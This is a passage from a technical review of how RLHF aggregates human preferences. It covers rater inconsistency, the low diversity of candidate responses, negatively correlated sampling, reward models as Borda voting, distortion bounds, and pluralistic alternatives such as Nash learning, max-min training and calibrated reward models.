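Both problems occur in preference data, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They think raters probably do have a real preference when one response is plainly better, so not every rating is suspect. A constructed preference also carries some information about the rater's values, unlike a non-attitude. For example, someone who would pick the response in favour of car-free streets in 75 percent of settings leans towards it, and training on that choice can be defensible.

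The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish choices that reflect settled views from choices made at random. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters have settled views on car-free streets, 42 in favour and 18 against, and the other 40 pick at random. On average, 62 of the 100 raters will choose the response in favour. A developer would see the same total if all 100 had settled views and 62 supported the policy.

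### How often raters contradict themselves

Detecting a non-attitude requires at least two answers from the same person to the same question, and few preference datasets include such repeated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close. In PRISM, participants scored models' responses from 1 to 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The team looked in each dataset for pairs of similar items that one person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20 percent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure is probably too high, because four of the seven pairs of prompts behind it differed in ways that could justify different ratings.

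The paper also reports that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on more than half of their similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 20 percent. The higher figure seems to come from a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs with matching prompts. PRISM participants scored up to four responses to each opening prompt, so many of those pairs may be two different responses, in which case a gap between the scores would be an ordinary preference.

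The clearest evidence is 44 cases in which a PRISM participant scored the same response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. A developer could not learn that person's opinion of Kanye West from either score.

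Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in carrying out the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. The labels depend on the researchers' own judgment of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content. On that basis, they classed all 18 cases of small talk, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the team classed none of them as non-attitudes. The cases also don't show how common the problem is, because the team selected them for being inconsistent.

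PluriHarms gives some evidence about how wording affects ratings, since it includes three pairs of prompts that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. In 70.8 percent of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7 percent they were more than 30 points apart. For the two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2 percent of comparisons had gaps that large, and one person rated one version 100 and the other 0. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

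Neither dataset tests choices between two responses, which are what RLHF usually collects. People might be steadier in their choices than in their scores, because a score can change a lot without changing which response is rated higher.

### What a filter for consistency removes

An obvious remedy is to drop the raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what this would do to PluriHarms, using a different measure of consistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person $a$ who had rated at least five prompts in theme $t$, the team calculated

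$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

The ratio is the variance of the person's ratings within the theme divided by the average variance of equally large sets drawn at random from all of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme.

The team then simulated a small rating project. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 points as the dividing line. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. In the detailed results, 17 prompts flipped when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when all five came from the less consistent half. They did not simulate drawing raters from a randomly chosen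 half, so some of the flips might have happened with any change of raters.

The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average, so dropping the other half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The filter removes more permissive people, and it's not clear that their ratings are worse. Someone who finds a mild request about animal cruelty harmless and a graphic one very harmful will have a high ratio, even if they would give the same ratings next month, while someone who rates every prompt in the theme 100 will have a low one.

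Such a filter could easily make a sample less representative, and a demographic check probably wouldn't reveal the change. In the team's analysis, age, income, politics, religion and other traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency among the 97 raters. After filtering, the remaining raters would be demographically similar to the original group but have stricter views about harm.

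Filtering on true repeats would avoid penalising people who draw distinctions, but it would still change which population the data describe. Among the 100 raters in the example, dropping the 40 who pick at random raises support for car-free streets from 62 to 70 percent. The higher figure is right for residents with settled views. Among all residents, though, 42 percent are in favour, 18 percent are against and 40 percent have no settled view. A guarantee would have to specify whether it covers all residents or only those with settled views.

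Developers could record how certain and consistent raters are by letting them answer "unsure" and by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve the reward model.

### When no response expresses the rater's view

If every candidate response favours car-free streets, someone who opposes them can only choose among arguments in favour. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people and tested 21 language models to find out how well the models' usual responses cover what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender,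 education and region, and in the United States also on race.

The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or advice on stage fright. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put autonomy, diversity and participation first.

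Each participant saw 20 of the prompts, with four responses to each. The researchers picked three by hand, one for each end of a dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of these values. In every country, the scores were centred near the balanced point but spread widely on both sides.

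The 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced response. GPT-4o matched the researchers' labels on 80 to 91 percent of the responses they had labelled by hand. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

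Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English responses aligned with only 41 percent of people's preference scores. These are the people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. The other 59 percent scored below every model on at least one dimension. The figure does not measure how many people liked the models' answers.

It also leaves out every choice of the default Llama response, because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. But participants picked the default often, from 35 percent of the time in India to 61 percent in the United States, so many of them were apparently happy with what a model writes unprompted. When the researchers counted these choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, although a substantial share in every country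 stayed on the survival side.

The exclusion also makes individual scores noisy. About 70 percent of the prompts concerned the two dimensions, so an average American would have had only five or six usable choices across both, and some of the spread among people must be chance. The models' scores are steadier because they average over all the relevant prompts. People probably do differ more than models do, but comparing these scores overstates how much more.

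### Why candidate responses resemble one another

Developers usually produce candidate responses by running the same prompt several times. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The runs are independent, so what the model writes in one has no effect on the next. If each run has probability $p$ of expressing a certain value, the chance that a set of $n$ responses expresses it at least once is

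$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$, the chance that a single response expresses a value, is 4 percent, about 15 percent of sets of four responses will include that value. Zhang and colleagues found that rate for traditional values, averaged across models, and a rate of 30 percent for survival values. With $p$ at 4 percent, a developer would need 23 runs to have a 60 percent chance of getting one traditional response, which is more than raters could realistically compare. Changing the temperature did not reliably help, as more random token choices can change a response's wording without changing its values.

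Sampling from several models may not solve the problem, because there is evidence that different models give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each open-ended question 50 times. The 50 most similar responses to a question came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had given distinctive answers.

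*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original study overstates the convergence. The study treated two responses as alike if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, but 20 to 32 percent of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. However, the study collected no human answers for comparison, so it can't show how much of that convergence is unusual.

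Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses, alongside many rarer images. A metaphor isn't a political view, but a similar pattern in political responses would explain why sets of four so seldom include a traditional one. Changing the prompt might then be an easier remedy than retraining, because the models can already produce the alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the variety of responses.

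### Asking for responses that differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Their version needs only a change of prompt:

1. The developer adds an instruction to the user's prompt, asking for four responses "that represent diverse values".
2. The model writes all four in a single output, so it produces each one with the earlier ones already in its context. If the first response is secular, the instruction makes a second secular response less likely.
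3. Software splits the output at markers between the responses, and the rater sees four separate candidates.

In symbols, ordinary sampling draws a set of four with the probability on the left, and the new method with the probability on the right:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{4} \pi(y_k \mid x) \qquad\qquad \prod_{k=1}^{4} \pi(y_k \mid x', y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

Here $x'$ is the user's prompt with the added instruction. On the right, each response depends on those before it.

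When someone who was procrastinating asked GPT-4o for a chat, all four ordinary responses began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the instruction, one response defended taking a break, and another tried to steer the user back to the task. Across the 60 survey prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival response rose from 30 to 53 percent, though the instruction named neither value. Still, 40 percent of sets contained no traditional response, so a rater who wanted one could not have chosen it.

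To see what training could learn from each kind of candidate, Zhang and colleagues took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of responses. One came from repeated runs of Llama 3.3 70B, one was PRISM's original set from 21 models, and one came from Llama with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o played the rater and always picked the response that best expressed one assigned value. The team then trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original did. A result of 50 percent means that training made no difference. For the model with 8 billion parameters, trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, the results were as follows:

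| Assigned value | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

The team tried four methods on two model sizes for each of the four values. In 31 of the 32 combinations, the negatively correlated candidates gave the best result. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt, without any training.

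The rater in this experiment pursued a single aim consistently, so the weak results with ordinary candidate responses must come largely from the responses themselves. A perfect sample of people with settled views would have the same problem. But the experiment tested whether a model could learn one value at a time, and a developer who wants to reflect a divided public has to teach the model a mixture of values.

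GPT-4o also chose the winners and graded the results. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, its accuracy was 85.8 percent on the traditional dimension and 78.3 percent on the survival dimension. Its errors matter less for comparing kinds of candidates, since it assessed all of them, but the win rates measure how well training captured GPT-4o's choices rather than people's.

### The Community Alignment dataset

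Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters were told to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. They chose among four responses to each prompt. For the first prompt in a conversation, three of the responses were negatively correlated and one was a default response. For later prompts, all four were negatively correlated.

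Two features of the dataset help test the second premise. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 prompts, whereas in PRISM usually only one person judged each pair. Raters also explained 44 percent of their choices, which can show whether they cared about a response's values or, say, its tone. Neither feature rules out non-attitudes. People can make up a reason as they write, and the quality checks mainly tested for inattention. In one check, only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt, so a rater with no opinions could have picked it out.

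The raters were less representative than the people in the YouGov survey. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education, partly because everyone needed some English to follow the instructions. About a third of the Americans in this subset described themselves as left-leaning and about one in seven as right-leaning.

The evidence that negatively correlated sampling works also covers only two broad dimensions of values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these don't capture everything people disagree about, and that their positive result is therefore weaker than their negative one. Ordinary sampling is inadequate if it misses even such prominent differences, but success on these two dimensions is little evidence of success on others. For example, a model asked for diverse values might write about car-free streets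 from the standpoints of health, climate and local business, but support them in every response.

One model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the candidate responses in Community Alignment, so the range of views depends on what that model produces when asked for diversity. It also drafted the prompts used with many raters, and was told to avoid politics, human rights and civil rights in them. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but the part of the dataset in which many people judge the same responses leaves out most of the questions that divide the public politically.

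## How one reward score settles disagreement between people

Even when the raters match the population and their choices reflect settled views, the reward model still has to reduce conflicting choices to one score per response. The third premise is that these scores preserve how people's views are divided.

With two responses, the scores are enough to work out how raters split. For example, the 0.85-point gap between the responses about car-free streets implies that 70 percent of raters preferred the one in favour. With three responses, the majority's favourite may not even get the highest score.

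### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose raters compare three responses about car-free streets. Response A recommends a broad expansion, B recommends an expansion with exemptions, and C recommends keeping current access. In this city, 60 percent of residents rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

A wins every direct contest, since 60 percent prefer it to B and 60 percent prefer it to C. But everyone prefers B to C, which helps B's overall record. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the responses win these shares of their comparisons:

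$$A: \frac{0.6 + 0.6}{2} = 0.6 \qquad B: \frac{0.4 + 1.0}{2} = 0.7 \qquad C: \frac{0.4 + 0}{2} = 0.2$$

This share is the Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. An 18th-century voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda elects the candidate with the highest such score. The rule elects B here, and a Bradley–Terry reward model also scores B highest.

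The agreement is no accident. Take a single prompt, and let $D$ be the distribution that the candidate responses come from. Suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that each response can receive any score, independently of the others. The best-fitting scores $r^*$ then rank responses exactly as Borda's rule does:

$$\text{Borda}(y) > \text{Borda}(y') \iff r^*(y) > r^*(y')$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change to one response's score cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is zero. Working out the derivative gives

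$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y) - r^*(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

Here $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The left side is the average win rate for $y$ predicted from the rewards, and the right side is its actual average win rate. (A response compared with itself counts as a tie.) Every response is compared with the same alternatives, so the left side depends only on $r^*(y)$ and rises with it. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

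The equation ensures that the predicted average win rates are correct, but predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. In the example, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 points above A and 1.5 above C. They predict that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do, and that 82 percent prefer B to C, when everyone does. The two errors cancel because 58 and 82 average to 70, which is B's true average win rate. The scores rank B above A even though most people prefer A, yet no other set of scores fits the data better.

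Training against these scores doesn't recover the lost information. Suppose the reference model writes each response a third of the time. If the penalty for moving away from the reference model has weight $\beta = 1$, the optimal model writes A 38 percent of the time, B 51 percent and C 11 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes B about 95 percent of the time. Neither result resembles the residents' first choices, which are 60 percent A, 40 percent B and 0 percent C, and no value of $\beta$ would make A more frequent than B.

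If the developer removes C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score, even though no resident has changed their mind and nobody ranked C first. So the developer's choice of candidates can determine which view wins.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, produced this reversal in a small language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They invented a population that ranked the colours blue, red and green in the same pattern, and drew 2,048 comparisons from it. After RLHF, the model named red almost every time, although 60 percent of the population preferred blue. When they left green out of the data, the trained model named blue.

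B could be the right answer, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 percent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. Critics of the rule reply that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. A city looking for a compromise might well want B, but a model that always recommends B does not reflect the division of opinion.

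The theorem also describes an ideal case. A real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. As a result, the fitted scores can fail even a minimal requirement for a voting rule, which is to rank one response above another when everyone prefers it. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen with reward models that add up fixed features of a response. The proof constructs such a case but doesn't show how often one arises.

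### Majority labels and near-duplicates

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the dissenting votes as noise. In the example, the training data would then record that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A gets the highest score. Ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule.

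This small change in preparing the data switches the winner from B to A. It also discards information about the size of the minority, because a 51 percent majority produces the same label as a 99 percent majority. With perfectly consistent labels like these, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, so the final gaps between scores depend on when training stopped and not on how many people disagreed.

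The outcome also depends on how many versions of each answer the raters see. Suppose that a developer samples six responses and gets four paraphrases of B, along with one A and one C. People have no real preference among the paraphrases, so each wins half its comparisons with the others. A still wins 60 percent of its comparisons. Each version of B now wins

$$\frac{0.4 + 3 \times 0.5 + 1.0}{5} = 0.58$$

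and A gets the highest score. The extra copies of B have hurt B, because its easy win over C now makes up a smaller part of its record. Repeated sampling from one model tends to produce similar responses, so this could happen without anyone intending it.

Software can remove exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Four paraphrases of B would then together have roughly the weight of one response. If people's preferences change smoothly between similar responses, adding a near-duplicate hardly affects the scores. However, the developer still has to choose a measure of similarity, and two responses that differ only by the word "not" may be close by one measure and far apart by another. The weights also don't justify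 C's influence on the contest between A and B.

### How much average satisfaction RLHF can lose

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose each resident values each response between 0 and 1. If the 60 percent value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 1, then B has the higher average value, 0.94 against 0.60. If the 60 percent instead value B at only 0.1 and the 40 percent value it at 0.2, the rankings stay the same, but B's average falls to 0.14, well below A's 0.60.

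Researchers measure the resulting loss by distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility obtained}}$$

Utility here means the value a person places on a response. A method's distortion measures how far the utility people get falls below what they could have had, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people in the worst case get half the utility they could have had.

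Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated bounds for RLHF on a single prompt. They assume that each person chooses somewhat at random, preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(y_1) - u(y_2)))$, where $u$ is that person's utility. The number $\eta$ (they write $\beta$) measures how decisive people are. With $\eta = 5$, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. When $\eta$ is large and comparisons are plentiful, the bounds on worst-case distortion are approximately as follows:

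| Method | Free to move away from the reference model | Kept close to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between $\eta$ and $\eta^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $\eta/2$ | $\eta/2$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least $\eta/2$ | At least $\eta/2$ |

The last row shows that better merging can't remove all of the loss. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which a small minority value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the majority slightly prefer every other response to the special one. The group sizes are set so that every comparison ends in a tie, so the data can't be used to tell which response is special. The ties hide a difference in average utility because a strong preference moves the win rate less, relative to its strength, than a weak one does. With $\eta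 = 5$, the special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others, and no method can find it except by luck.

Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences without a single score, does as well as this limit allows. The exponential loss under RLHF arises when raters compare responses that the reference model rarely writes. Suppose there are three responses, X, Y and Z. Nearly everyone likes Z best and X a little, while a tiny minority likes only Y. Almost every comparison is between Z and one of the other two. X and Y both usually lose, but the minority's votes give Y a slightly better record, so Y scores above X. This does no harm if the model can learn to write Z, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never writes Z, the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps Z out of reach, and training favours Y over X even though hardly anyone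 values Y.

Gölz and colleagues recognised that their example relied on this mismatch and left open what happens without it. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues addressed that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by analysing RLHF with clipped rewards, which limits extreme scores. Haghtalab worked on both papers. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows in proportion to $\eta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the reference model writes it. If the two distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to $\eta$, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. In their lay summary, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues call the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

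The reply removes the most alarming objection to RLHF as a way of pleasing people on average. It also gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of responses that their reference model would write. This is in tension with negatively correlated sampling, which shows raters views that a model seldom expresses. The loss may be small, but a developer who wants both varied candidate responses and low distortion has to balance the two.

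### Satisfying people and representing them

A method can have perfect distortion while representing only the majority. Suppose that 70 percent of residents value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other 30 percent value them the other way around. Always giving the majority's response yields an average utility of 0.70, while giving each response in proportion to its support yields $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. Maximizing average utility here means never giving the minority's response.

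With the three responses A, B and C, the conflict shows up between methods. The following results assume that each resident values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0, and that there is no penalty for distance:

| Method | What it aims for | How often it gives A, B, C | Average utility | Utility of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Highest Borda score | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
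| Nash learning | No alternative that most people prefer | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Max-min training | Best result for the worst-off group | 33%, 67%, 0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Population-proportional alignment | Each answer as often as people rank it first | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Calibrated reward models, sampled by weight | Reward models that divide as people do | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

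Standard RLHF has the highest average here partly because the assumed values are evenly spaced, which suits Borda's rule best. If the 60 percent cared little for B, always giving A would have a higher average. The frequencies for proportional alignment and calibrated reward models would not change, because neither method uses the strength of people's preferences.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

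In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, without giving either a score of its own. They then look for a language model $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. For one prompt, and without a penalty for distance from a reference model, the solution is a voting rule called a maximal lottery. It assigns each response a probability so that no alternative is preferred to a response drawn from the lottery more than half the time. In practice, developers approximate the solution by training the model against versions of itself.

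If one response beats every other by majority vote, it is called a Condorcet winner, and the lottery always selects it. A is a Condorcet winner, so removing C or adding exact copies of B makes no difference. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a copy of their small model with a method of this kind, it gave the majority's favourite colour both with and without the third option. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates remain a problem, because even a very close paraphrase can shift the lottery.

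Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. All three colours have the same Borda score. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment, RLHF produced a model that always answered green, although nothing in the data favoured it, while their alternative produced each colour about a third of the time.

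That result matches proportional representation only because the example is symmetric. Suppose 40 percent of people rank A, B, C, another 35 percent rank B, C, A, and 25 percent rank C, A, B. Majorities still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but the maximal lottery now selects A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent. B comes up least often, although more people rank it first than C, because the lottery depends on the margins of the pairwise contests and not on how many people rank each option first.

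Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that when there are two responses and slightly more than half of people prefer one, both RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty select it every time. If a few people change their minds and the majority shifts, both methods select the other response every time. Nash learning has strong guarantees about majorities and average utility, but it doesn't guarantee that a minority's view will appear.

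### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues prove that RLHF with a single reward can't align a model with people's preferences when those preferences are sufficiently diverse. They argue that it follows the majority and ignores the minority. The example with A, B and C shows that the majority doesn't always win, but whichever group wins, one score has to serve both.

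Their alternative fits a separate reward model $r_g$ to each group $g$, then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. Leaving out the penalty for distance, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

In the city, giving A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time leaves both groups with an average utility of 0.67, and no other mixture gives the worse-off group more. This protects people from being ignored, but it isn't proportional because the objective doesn't include group sizes. The mixture would be the same if the groups made up 99 percent and 1 percent of the city.

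The developer also has to decide who belongs to which group and put the groups' scores on a common scale. People's choices between responses determine only the gaps between scores. If the developer added two points to every score in one group's reward model, the model would fit that group's choices equally well, but a different group might count as worst off.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that max-min training performs poorly when the group with the lowest reward is a minority. The training relies on that group's reward model, which is likely to be inaccurate because few of the comparisons come from the group. For example, a representative pool of 1,000 raters would include only 20 people from a 2 percent minority.

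Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning what groups' preferences have in common from the whole dataset, and using each group's own choices to learn how it differs. Both groups in the city may like clear and accurate responses, for instance, so the minority's reward model can learn this from everyone's choices. *SharedRep-RLHF* explains that the method reduces to ordinary max-min training if the groups share nothing. In the team's experiments, the method improved win rates by up to 20 percent. It should help least with preferences peculiar to the minority, since other people's choices reveal little about them.

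### Giving each answer its share

Population-proportional alignment focuses directly on the residents' first choices. Kim and colleagues examine what can be inferred from the pairwise results about how many people rank each response first, without assuming that the developer knows which group each rater belongs to.

The results set an upper limit. Only 40 percent of residents prefer B to A, so at most 40 percent can rank B first. For each response $y_i$, the limit $u_i$ is its worst result in any contest, and the method gives each response a probability in proportion to its limit:

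$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j) \qquad\qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the city, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, so the method recovers the true shares exactly.

Pairwise results can't always show people's first choices, because the same results sometimes fit several populations. Suppose that half of one population ranks A, B, C and the other half ranks C, B, A. In a second population, half rank B, A, C and the rest rank C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison is a tie in both populations, even though nobody in the first ranks B first and half of the second do. No method that uses only the pairwise shares can match people's first choices in both. The third premise therefore fails for distributional pluralism even before anyone fits a reward model.

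Kim and colleagues' method gives each response a third of the time in both of these populations. Whatever the population, each response receives at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its proper share, which is two thirds here. A developer can calculate this figure from the data to see how strong the guarantee is for a given question. The guarantee may be weak when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that, with $M$ responses, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee every response more than $2/M$ of its proper share in every population, which is a tenth for 20 responses.

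They also prove that no method can both be proportional in this sense and always select a Condorcet winner. In the city, selecting the Condorcet winner means always giving A and never B. Their method therefore includes an adjustable setting that moves it from proportional shares towards a single winner.

A test on film recommendations shows that making recommendations proportional can make them less popular overall. The test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and measured how often people would prefer the recommended film to one picked at random. RLHF scored 77.8 percent and Nash learning 77.1 percent, but both gave no chance to at least one film that some people ranked first. With the proportional setting, the new method scored only 59.9 percent, but every film received at least 49 percent of its proportional share.

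The evidence from language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on simulated preferences among ten colours. The proportional setting gave the worst-served colour 9 percent of its proper share, compared with almost nothing under DPO, but lowered the win rate against the original model from 86 to 62 percent. The methods differed much less on 52,000 ordinary prompts, for which GPT-4.1 simulated people's preferences. When the simulated groups disagreed about how expert a response should be, the worst-served group received 14 percent of its share under the proportional setting and 13 percent under DPO.

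### Reward models that disagree as people do

Another option is to keep several reward models that can rank responses differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the city, two reward models are enough. One ranks A first, then B, then C, with weight 0.6, and the other ranks B first, then C, then A, with weight 0.4.

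To allow for error, let $p^*$ be the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\hat{p}$ the weighted share of reward models that do. The set is calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p}(x,y_1,y_2) - p^*(x,y_1,y_2))^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses from the reference model. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of roughly $1/\varepsilon$ reward models can achieve this, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known preferences, so they use an approximate procedure. They train one reward model on the recorded shares, train the next on whatever error remains, and adjust the weights after each addition.

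The procedure was tested on four datasets with several judgments per pair, though in one, PersonalLLM, the judgments came from models. The benchmark was a single reward model that always picks the majority's choice. On a pair where people split 70 to 30, its squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Sets of two to four reward models had a lower average error than this benchmark on prompts outside the training data, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

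The benchmark is fairly easy to beat because it counts only which response the single model ranks higher, even though the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores can also express a 70–30 split. But a calibrated set can express every combination of splits, including ones that single scores can't, as the contest between A and B showed.

A developer can train a separate language model against each reward model. Showing users a response from each language model would serve Overton pluralism, letting users pick a model would serve steerable pluralism, and choosing one at random according to the weights would serve distributional pluralism. Halpern and colleagues did not train these language models. To check that the reward models differed, they had each one rank the same 100 responses to a prompt, and found that the rankings varied. They also think a neutral answer is often safer than any of these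 options on highly contested issues.

Pairwise calibration, like the pairwise data, cannot distinguish between groups of rankings that split the same way on every pair. In the population where half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, a set with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B would be perfectly calibrated. Sampling from it would produce B half the time, although nobody ranks B first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching people's choices among three or more options requires asking them about three or more options at once.

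Linking two choices by the same person can also help. In the population that ranks A, B, C or C, B, A, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. In the population that ranks B, A, C or C, A, B, anyone who prefers A to B prefers C to B. The totals are identical, but two answers from each person would distinguish the populations. Standard training discards this information even when developers have it. OpenAI, for example, split the InstructGPT raters' rankings into separate pairs. For the Community Alignment prompts that many people judged, a developer could count how many picked each of the four responses.

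## Why representation on average does not secure it for each prompt

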